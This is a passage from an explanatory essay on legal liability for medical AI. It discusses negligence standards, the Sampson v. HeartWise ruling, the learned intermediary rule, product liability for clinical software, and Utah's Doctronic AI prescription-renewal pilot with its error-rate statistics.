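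They would therefore change the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctors.

Their prediction about the law has not come true so far. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, still calls it an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using accurate AI. American courts usually protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of her colleagues accept, so doctors can probably keep working without AI for some time after most of the profession has adopted it. It is also hard to say when a machine has become demonstrably superior, since it may be better with some patients and worse with others.

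A more serious problem with their remedy is that requiring a doctor to participate may make the diagnosis worse. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI working alone is likely to overtake doctors who use AI. Medical Economics quotes its claim that where AI is consistently better than humans, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids". EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the essay's authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla. Both therefore have money at stake. But independent trials on written cases have also found that doctors using AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

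Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between society's interest in keeping doctors who can diagnose and each patient's interest in getting the most accurate diagnosis available today. A rule that makes every patient accept a less accurate diagnosis to benefit future patients is hard to defend. A sampling check would require much less. Doctors could diagnose a random share of patients before seeing the AI's answer, then look at it before treating anyone. This would keep doctors in practice and produce some diagnoses independent of the AI, without denying any patient its advice.

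### Berz's conditions

Berz concludes that doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow AI, however good its statistics. A duty to use a system could arise if regulators had approved it, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and doctors could find out what it was designed for, what data it was built from and where it performs poorly. A duty to follow a particular recommendation would also require an understandable explanation of it.

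Once those conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the system has to explain why. She might say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that he was unlike the patients it was designed for. General unease would not be enough. English courts have already questioned doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), where a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer a patient.

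Part of the argument is that negligence law deals with individuals. In cases about drug side effects and asbestos, English judges have been reluctant to treat population statistics as proof of what happened to one person. A patient who says her doctor should have followed the AI would likewise have to show that it was better than that doctor in her case. Berz also fears that if the law looked only at average accuracy, racial minorities and patients with rare conditions could suffer more mistakes so that everyone else had fewer. The worry has some basis, since one study Berz cites found that widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

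But letting doctors ignore a better tool will harm other patients. Suppose doctors miss 10% of a certain kind of tumour and a new tool misses 6%. Among 1,000 patients with the tumour, doctors who ignore the tool will miss 40 more cases than the tool would. Those 40 patients are individuals too, even though nobody can identify them in advance. If NICE has not yet endorsed the tool, or nobody can explain its output, none of them could win by arguing that the doctor had a duty to follow it.

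The concern about minorities does not always favour the doctor either. Suppose the tool misses 12% of tumours in an under-represented group, more than it misses in other patients, but doctors miss 15%. The group is still better off with the tool, and a doctor who ignored it to protect them would harm them. Her discretion protects them only if the tool does worse than she does on patients like them, and someone has to measure that.

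Requiring an explanation is the weakest of the conditions. Berz concedes that aids to interpretation can overwhelm doctors, and in the experiments in the previous section, explanations often made wrong advice more convincing. Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Berz replies that regulators hold drugs to clearer standards of safety and efficacy than they do AI. That is a good reason to demand better trials of AI, with separate results for different groups of patients, but a much weaker reason to let a doctor disregard a tool that has passed such trials.

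Endorsement is easier to defend, because an individual doctor cannot assess the evidence for a tool. But it can be slow, and hospitals have work to do before they can use a tool. Berz notes that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary. It would be harsh to call a doctor negligent for not using a system that her hospital had not finished installing. A patient might have a better claim against a hospital that left an endorsed tool unused for years.

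### Records and second opinions

Berz would also make it risky for a hospital to delete an inconvenient alert. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements. A court might do the same for a patient if a hospital had a duty to keep the AI's output and did not. In a later case, *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the judge refused to apply this reasoning to a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, once those provisions apply.

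Good records can also help the radiologist. If she writes down what she saw before the alert appeared and why she dismissed it, she can show a jury that she took the alert seriously. Without a note, she may have to defend a decision she made years earlier and no longer remembers.

For serious disagreements between a doctor and an AI system, Berz suggests a second opinion from another doctor. This takes far less time than having radiologists read every scan twice. In the earlier example, the radiologist disagreed with the AI on 55 of the 100 scans with alerts and missed a bleed on five of those 55. If the AI raises an alert on 5% of scans, the 100 alerts come from 2,000 scans, so a colleague would re-read fewer than 3% of all scans. A colleague who also spots nine out of ten bleeds would find four or five of those missed bleeds, though probably fewer in practice, because a bleed that one radiologist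 overlooks is often hard for another to see.

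## A heart-screening program and a death in Alabama

In August 2015, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, took ultrasound images of Joshua Sampson's heart. Software reported that the measurements were normal, and no doctor looked at the images before he died six weeks later. His widow, Alicia, sued the clinic, its doctors and the software's developer. The Alabama Supreme Court's decision, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Mendheim, 2023), is one of the few published rulings on whether a developer is liable to a patient for what its software reports to the patient's doctors.

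Sampson was 29. His father had died the previous December of a congenital defect of the right ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic that used a screening program called HeartWise. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic and licensed the program from a company in Austin, Texas.

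The program included up to 31 tests, which clinic staff performed. A technician used the ultrasound to measure Sampson's left ventricle. The clinic sent the figures to Texas, where HeartWise employees typed them into the software. The software compared each figure with fixed protocols that a University of Minnesota doctor had developed, and marked it normal or abnormal. It was much simpler than an AI system that reads the images itself.

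Saylor read Sampson's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and judged it normal. But he testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film and that he did not believe HeartWise had received the images. HeartWise's representative testified that no doctor at her company reviewed the figures, because the clinic's doctors were supposed to oversee the staff who did the tests. HeartWise had only the figures and relied on the clinic, which had the images but relied on the report.

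On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, he said this meant he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. Seventeen days later Sampson collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, had fatally disturbed his heartbeat.

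The ultrasound was a poor test for what the family feared, because it covered only the left ventricle and his father's defect was in the right. But hypertrophic cardiomyopathy usually thickens the left ventricle's wall, so a doctor who looked at the film might have noticed it. No court has decided whether this film showed it.

### What the court decided

The trial judge ruled for all the defendants in September 2022, four days before the trial date. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

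Alicia Sampson lost her negligence claim against HeartWise. She had accused the company of misreading the ultrasound, failing to diagnose her husband and failing to refer him to a cardiologist. The court held that the doctors were responsible for interpretation, diagnosis and referral. Under its licence agreement, HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the figures correctly and return the report. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But HeartWise could have made such a mistake only by entering wrong figures or using inaccurate protocols, and she had alleged neither.

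On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the program negligently by choosing inadequate tests. She had not made this claim in her complaint, and her own experts did not support it. One of them, the cardiologist Joseph Salloum, testified that the program was for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it. "I'm not criticizing HeartWise," he said. The ruling therefore leaves open a claim by a patient who pleads negligent design from the start and has an expert to support it.

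The court's last reason could protect developers more broadly. The court treated errors in diagnosis and treatment as medical malpractice, which an Alabama statute governs, and both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a health care provider under that statute. HeartWise therefore could not be at fault for the errors that the widow described. That result is reasonable for a program that compares figures with fixed limits. But an AI system that reads the film and reports no abnormality does the work that the doctors left undone here, and by the same reasoning its developer could escape a negligence claim over a missed diagnosis.

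The widow's fraud claim over HeartWise's marketing survived. A brochure said the program "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease, and the widow said the company's website had made similar promises. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the website together before booking, but she thought he would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone. The majority held that a jury could find that the website had helped persuade him. A dissenting justice objected that nobody knew which statements he had read, if any. The court did not consider whether the statements were false or had led to his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw its sign and brochures only after he arrived for his appointment.

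The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds. The defendants had asked the trial judge to rule only on the fraud claim, but the judge had ruled on everything. Two justices dissented because the widow had not first asked the trial judge to correct the mistake. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the doctors had been careless, and no later ruling appears to have been published.

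HeartWise argued that its software was like an x-ray, which a doctor orders, interprets and acts on. But an x-ray gives the doctor a picture to interpret, whereas HeartWise's report gave the clinic a conclusion about images the company had not seen. HeartWise also compared its software to laboratory tests. That comparison is fairer, since laboratories often mark results as normal or abnormal and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

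The court never mentioned the learned intermediary rule although, like the rule, it placed the doctors between the developer and the patient. The rule might have applied to the complaint's allegation that all the defendants failed to inform Sampson of the tests' limitations, but the court did not discuss that allegation separately.

### The learned intermediary rule

A manufacturer must normally warn likely users about its product's dangers. American courts made an exception for prescription drugs in the mid-twentieth century, and a federal appeals court first used the phrase "learned intermediary" in 1966, in a case about eye damage from the drug chloroquine. The best-known statement of the rule comes from a case the drug company lost.

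In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. The vaccine contained weakened live virus, which in very rare cases causes polio. Anita fell ill about two weeks later and was left paralysed from the waist down. The manufacturer, Wyeth, had enclosed a warning with every vial. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not pass these warnings on to parents, and no doctor was present.

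*Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Wisdom, 1974) upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth. Judge John Minor Wisdom agreed that a drug company ordinarily has to warn only the prescribing doctor, because prescription drugs are complex and the doctor has the training to weigh their dangers and knows the patient. He called the doctor's choice "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". His contrast with over-the-counter medicines implies a third reason, that a patient can get a prescription drug only through a doctor.

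But nobody had made an individual judgment about Anita. Wyeth said it had not known how the clinic would give the vaccine. Wisdom replied that Wyeth had ample reason to know, since its own expert had testified that the industry knew most people received the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. Wyeth therefore had to warn the parents or make sure the health department did. LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* describes how another appeals court had earlier imposed the same duty for a national vaccination campaign, in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968).

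Courts have disagreed about further exceptions. Five users of the contraceptive Norplant argued that the rule should not apply to their claims over its side effects, but they lost in a decision by the federal appeals judge E. Grady Jolly (1999). The same year, in another Norplant case, New Jersey's highest court held that the rule does not protect a company that advertises a drug directly to patients.

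The rule limits only claims that a manufacturer failed to warn. A patient can still sue the manufacturer over a contaminated batch, or sue a doctor who ignored a warning or failed to pass it on. But a claim over the warning becomes much harder to win. Under a Texas rule quoted in *McNeil v. Wyeth*, a warning to the doctor is legally adequate if it specifically mentions the circumstances the patient complains of. The patient must also prove that a poor warning caused the harm, usually by showing that the doctor would have acted differently after a better one. Rozlyn Ackermann blamed the antidepressant Effexor for her husband's suicide, but she lost in a 2008 decision by Judge Edith Jones because she had not proved causation.

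California made causation easier to prove in *Himes v. Somatics*, a 2024 decision of the state's Supreme Court summarized in Xu (2026), *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*. A patient there can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have relayed a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have declined the treatment.

The difference could matter for medical AI. Suppose a developer tells doctors that its tool misses 6% of tumours when it misses 12%. A doctor who misses 15% herself might testify that she would have used the tool anyway. In most states, her testimony would probably defeat a patient's claim that the developer had failed to warn. In California, the patient could argue that if the doctor had told him the true figure, he would have asked for another test.

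### Doctors who cannot evaluate the output

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that advises doctors from AI that advises patients directly. They think that when a doctor makes the decision, the rule may still protect the developer against claims that it failed to warn the patient. *A New Intermediary* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, argues that AI could even strengthen the case for the rule. The rule assumes that doctors know more about prescription drugs than patients do, and that is at least as true of doctors who use AI.

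The first reason for the rule, that the doctor knows the patient, holds up well in Sampson's case. Staff at the clinic had met him and knew his age and why he had come. If Salloum was right, that was enough for the doctors to see, without understanding the software, that the program was unsuitable for him.

It is harder to assume that the doctor can weigh a warning about AI. Xu argues that the developer is often better placed than the doctor to detect an AI system's mistakes, the opposite of what the rule assumes. In Xu's main example, a language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for an 82-year-old and cites guideline language that does not exist. The drug's prescribing information calls for half that dose if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, a sign of poor kidney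 function. This patient meets all three. The doctor approves the higher dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

But a doctor could have caught this mistake by reading the prescribing information, about as easily as a lawyer can look up a case. The doctor with the brain scan is a better example for Xu, because that doctor has nothing comparable to look up. *Beyond Automation* similarly finds the comparison with drugs strained when a doctor cannot realistically verify how a system behaves.

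Developers can reasonably reply that doctors also cannot verify in advance what a drug will do to a particular patient. If one patient in 10,000 will suffer liver failure, the doctor doesn't know which one, but she can still decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. A developer that measures how often its tool misses tumours, and publishes separate figures for different kinds of patients, gives her similar information. This is a reason to protect developers who disclose their error rates, but not those who never measured them. It is also a reason for caution about the RISE Act, a proposed federal law that would extend similar protection to AI developers.

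The comparison with drugs is still imperfect. A doctor who prescribes a drug that can damage the liver can order blood tests and stop the drug if they look bad, but she may see no sign of a missed tumour until it has grown. Tschider (2025) warns in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* that FDA oversight may do little to prevent injuries from AI devices. If courts nevertheless assume that the agency and the doctor have protected the patient, more injured people will go without compensation.

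The third reason, control over access, depends on a doctor actually deciding what reaches the patient. *Reyes* suggests an exception for software whose advice doctors approve without considering it. Wyeth lost because it had reason to know that no doctor would make an individual judgment. An AI developer may have much better evidence of this, since software can record how long a doctor spends on each recommendation. In another of Xu's invented cases, clinicians have accepted 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" suicide assessments over the past year. That figure alone proves little, because clinicians should accept most of a good system's advice. But if they usually approved each assessment within two seconds, the developer could hardly claim to believe that they were reviewing them. No court appears to have applied *Reyes* to software in this way.

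### Whether clinical software is a product

How easily a patient can sue a developer depends largely on whether courts treat its software as a product or a service. A patient injured by a service generally has to prove that the provider was careless, while one injured by a defective product can also sue under strict liability, which can make the manufacturer pay even if it was not careless. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product.

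Evans and Pasquale argue in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that FDA regulation should change this. Congress gave the agency power over medical products, while the states license people who provide medical services. A state court that called FDA-regulated software a service would imply that the agency had exceeded its powers, and Evans and Pasquale expect courts to avoid that. Their argument works for the tool that reads brain scans. It is less helpful to patients harmed by software that is exempt from FDA regulation because a doctor can review its reasoning.

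They also point out that developers often use licence terms to shift liability to the hospitals and doctors who buy their software. A patient has not signed the licence, so it cannot take away his right to sue over a defective product. In *Sampson*, the court relied on HeartWise's licence agreement with the clinic to decide which tasks the company was responsible for.

Evans and Pasquale propose two kinds of lawsuit. In the first, a patient claims that the software has a manufacturing defect, meaning it departs from its intended design. If the developer said doctors could review the software's reasoning, the patient's lawyer could call the doctor as a witness and ask her to explain how the software reached its recommendation. If she couldn't, the lawyer would have proved the defect.

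This would discourage developers from making false claims about transparency, but it has two weaknesses. First, a manufacturing defect usually affects only some copies of a product, so if no copy of the software can explain its output, a court may decide that the problem lies in the design. Second, the patient would have to show that an explanation would have prevented the injury, and in several of the experiments on AI advice, doctors who saw reasons or citations still accepted wrong answers.

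In the second kind of lawsuit, a patient claims that the software's design was defective, for example because the developer trained it on too few people like him. He would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold the software. Better training data might be expensive or unavailable, but some alternatives cost very little. If HeartWise's program was unsuitable for people in their twenties, for instance, the company could have had it display a warning whenever a clinic entered an age under 30. The opinion doesn't mention whether HeartWise told the clinic which ages the program was for.

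Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for the defence side, accepted in 2026 that courts were increasingly willing to treat software as a product. Some courts ask whether each feature resembles a physical product. Others look at the whole app, as a Florida federal court did when it held that the dating app Grindr was a product. Still others allow claims about how software works but not about the ideas it expresses. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case that Etkin and Joralemon discuss, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot could be a product for claims about defective design. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the ruling.

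Developers can still argue that medical AI is a service. As Lanphear explains, a system that reads a patient's records and advises whether to seek care acts more like a triage nurse than a manufactured device. A court would judge the nurse by whether she took reasonable care, so it may seem unfair to hold the software to a stricter standard. Developers can also cite their safety testing as evidence that they followed the best available methods.

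Strict liability could also discourage hospitals from using better tools. Suppose one scan in 10,000 leads to a missed tumour for which a court awards $500,000. If the developer had to pay every time, it would need to add $50 to the price of each scan. A radiologist who missed twice as many tumours would be liable only when a patient could prove she had been careless, so a hospital might save money by using her instead. The problem is smaller for claims about defective design if the patient must identify a reasonable alternative, because showing that the tool made a mistake is then not enough to win. Evans and Pasquale agree that courts should consider the effect on innovation, but think slower adoption may be justified if the software harms patients who were under-represented in its training data.

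Lanphear thinks causation may be a developer's best defence, and it is also where the law gives developers the worst incentives. Stanford HAI suggests that a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because it is hard to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. Requiring records of the software's inputs and outputs would help patients prove causation even if nobody could explain how the model worked.

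### Advice that goes directly to patients

Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the learned intermediary rule's justification for protecting a manufacturer disappears when a chatbot advises a patient and no doctor is involved. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. According to Lutes and Hughes, in *When the Front Door Is an Algorithm*, it can connect to users' medical records and help them review test results, but it does not make diagnoses. Courts have not yet settled what a chatbot's developer owes the patient instead.

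Many people act on this kind of advice. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% said they had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of its answers. In a study from the same year, ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart and blood pressure medicine, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

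Developers usually tell users not to treat a chatbot's answers as medical advice. Lanphear warns that this disclaimer may not be enough if the product invites people to upload their records and ask whether they need emergency care. But a developer may still have a good factual defence, because the patient was often already ill, may have left out an important symptom, and could have seen a doctor.

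Winston & Strawn ask whether AI could become a learned intermediary. A drug company might give its warnings to an AI system, which would pass them on to patients. This could work well for delivering warnings. Anita Reyes's mother spoke mainly Spanish, and the nurse told her nothing about the vaccine's risks. A chatbot with access to Wyeth's leaflet could have explained them in Spanish. But under the existing rule, a patient can sue a doctor who fails to act on a warning. If the drug company had to warn only the chatbot, and the chatbot's developer could rely on a disclaimer, the patient might have nobody to sue.

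Etkin and Joralemon also expect pressure on doctors who had no part in the chatbot's advice. A reasonable doctor may soon have to ask patients whether they have used AI for advice about their symptoms or medicines. US hospitals already have to ask what patients are taking, but the answer may not reveal a drug that a patient has stopped because a chatbot told her to. In an American Medical Association survey, 29% of doctors said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

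This duty would come from ordinary malpractice law rather than the learned intermediary rule. A doctor could be liable for failing to discover advice she had never seen. This is less harsh than it sounds, because asking the patient takes only a few seconds. If the patient says she has stopped taking a blood thinner, the doctor can judge whether that is safe without knowing how the chatbot reached its answer.

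## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah who run out of a blood thinner have been able to ask an AI system to renew the prescription. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also offers a free medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Under Doctronic's agreement with the state, the system will eventually send most renewals straight to a pharmacy, and doctors will review only a sample afterwards. At last report, a doctor was still approving every renewal.

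Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Division of Professional Licensing signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025. A 2024 law lets them temporarily suspend rules for a company so that the state can study its product. The terms are public in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

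### What the system may do

The agreement lists 192 drugs, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, even though the same memorandum says that recent kidney tests are relevant to it.

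A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, any side effects, allergies or new illnesses, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she was due. The system also checks her other medicines for interactions.

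The system must hand the case to a doctor if it is complex or outside clinical guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor.

The licensing division agreed not to treat the AI prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed several telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. The most unusual waiver protects Doctronic's doctors. Each renewal is issued under a doctor's name, but the division will not discipline her over it if she relied on the AI, did nothing except be named as the prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient.

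Doctronic must report every month how many requests the system approved and refused, how often reviewing doctors agreed, and what users complained about. If it learns that a renewal caused harm, it must report that too.

### What 250 clean renewals can show

The agreement reduces doctors' review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

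Suppose doctors review n renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so if doctors find no serious errors in n renewals, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n when that limit is small. After 250 such clean renewals, the state could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Another 1,000 clean renewals would lower the limit to 0.24%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, doctors would need about 30,000 clean renewals.

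The original batch was even weaker evidence about the riskiest drugs. The list classes only five of its 192 drugs as blood thinners. If patients had requested all 192 equally often, the 250 renewals would have included six or seven for blood thinners, and seven renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of about one in three. Utah has since fixed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

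The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 clean renewals are compatible with a serious error rate of 2.4%. Doctronic's reviewers work from the information the AI has gathered, so they can catch bad reasoning more easily than missing facts. For example, an elderly patient on the blood thinner apixaban may need half the dose if his kidneys have got worse since his last blood test, but neither his pill bottle nor Surescripts will show the change. The AI could approve the full dose, and the reviewing doctor could agree.

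In the final stage, doctors would review a sample of the renewals, much as lawyers review a sample of the emails that software has rejected. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, a 5% sample would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten errors.

### Results and the position in late 2026

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor apparently saw only renewals that the first had not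 approved, so the second review could only raise it. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has started an independent evaluation.

Another company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric drugs under a similar agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, so rates of 91% or 97% would not have been enough. Doctronic's agreement lists how often it agrees with doctors as something to measure but sets no minimum.

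However, careful reviewers may disagree with an AI system too often for it to meet a high threshold. Utah officials told the medical licensing board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors disagree about one renewal in ten, a company that reports 99% agreement may simply have lenient reviewers.

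About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its system's disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. A doctor had approved every renewal, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how safely the system would work without that review.

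Doctors also thought 31% of the system's refusals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier reviews would then be of a more cautious version than the one in use.

The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the state does not appear to have announced whether it extended the agreement. The wider programme is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. Nolla's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, which goes beyond renewing a doctor's existing prescriptions. Michelle Mello, a Stanford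 professor of health law, had warned of such "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

### Objections and the harm from missed renewals

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He told the Associated Press that after six months he often finds a patient's situation has changed (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

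The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but not to the objection to the later stages, when doctors would no longer review most renewals in advance.

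In June the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement with doctors does not by itself show the system is safe. The college wanted independent studies of whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses drugs, or does worse for particular groups of patients. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's main evidence then was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which tested diagnosis and treatment plans rather than renewals.

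The FDA normally regulates software that advises patients directly, but it has indicated it will take a hands-off approach. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought federal permission.

Supporters reply that delay is dangerous too. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

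Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost. Utah has roughly 1% of the US population, so on his figures this difficulty would account for about 375 deaths a year in the state. That number includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom the AI system does not help. The state says it does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot has helped anyone.

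The memorandum is more convincing when it compares Doctronic with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. But the office concedes that missing records matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, like Doctronic's. To find out which approach is safer, the state could have independent doctors review a mix of renewals from Doctronic and ordinary clinics without knowing the source of each.

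The office decided not to require access to health records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note why any patient declines. It also proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Patients on apixaban, for instance, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Utah has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from Doctronic's list.

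### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic. It also requires the company to protect the two state bodies from claims arising from the pilot and says the state does not endorse the product.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, holds the AI system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. Neither the company nor the state appears to have published the policy's limits or exclusions. Insurance alone cannot set that standard, because an insurer can agree to pay for a company's negligence but cannot decide what counts as negligence. Mello says that courts have not worked out the liability of such a company, mostly because nobody has brought them a case that raises the question.

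Utah now requires companies in the programme to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects patients less, since a young company may not have enough money to pay a large award. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch. If only one renewal in 100,000 led to a $500,000 award, the average cost would be $5 per renewal, more than the fee. Ruling out an error rate that high would take about 300,000 renewals without an error.

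For the first months of the pilot, Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The office now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. A court might have refused to enforce the old terms, but they could still have discouraged a patient from suing.

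The state also says there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", because a doctor's name is on it, and that the licensing standards for such doctors are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the waiver in the signed agreement, which the state's published list of changes does not mention. A patient could still try to sue the named doctor, but would have to show what the doctor did wrong in a decision she never saw. The engineer in the Virgin Islands who lent out his seal was disciplined by his board, whereas Utah has promised not to discipline a doctor who lends her name to Doctronic's renewals. Utah is, however, doing this openly and as an experiment.

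### What changes when the company is accountable

An injured patient may be better off with a claim against an insured company than with one against a doctor who barely remembers the case. Doctronic has to log every decision, so the patient's lawyer can see the system's questions and the patient's answers. The company can also correct a fault for everyone at once, whereas disciplining one doctor does not stop others from making the same mistake. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, without a hearing like the 27-day one held before the Hyatt engineers lost their licences.

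But a single fault can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices. A company can treat damages as a business expense, and if the state ends the pilot, it loses one product in one state. A doctor who loses her licence may lose her career, so she has a strong reason to refuse a renewal that looks wrong, even when her employer wants more approvals. The agreement gives nobody at Doctronic a comparable personal stake in an individual renewal.

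Utah could restore part of that stake by narrowing the waiver so that the named doctor answers for the rules the system follows, for reviewing the monthly sample honestly, and for stopping renewals of a drug when the sample shows a problem. She cannot answer for each of 10,000 renewals she has not read, but she can do these tasks, and the licensing division could discipline her if she neglected them.

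## Who should pay: the RISE Act, the American Medical Association's plan and the EU directive

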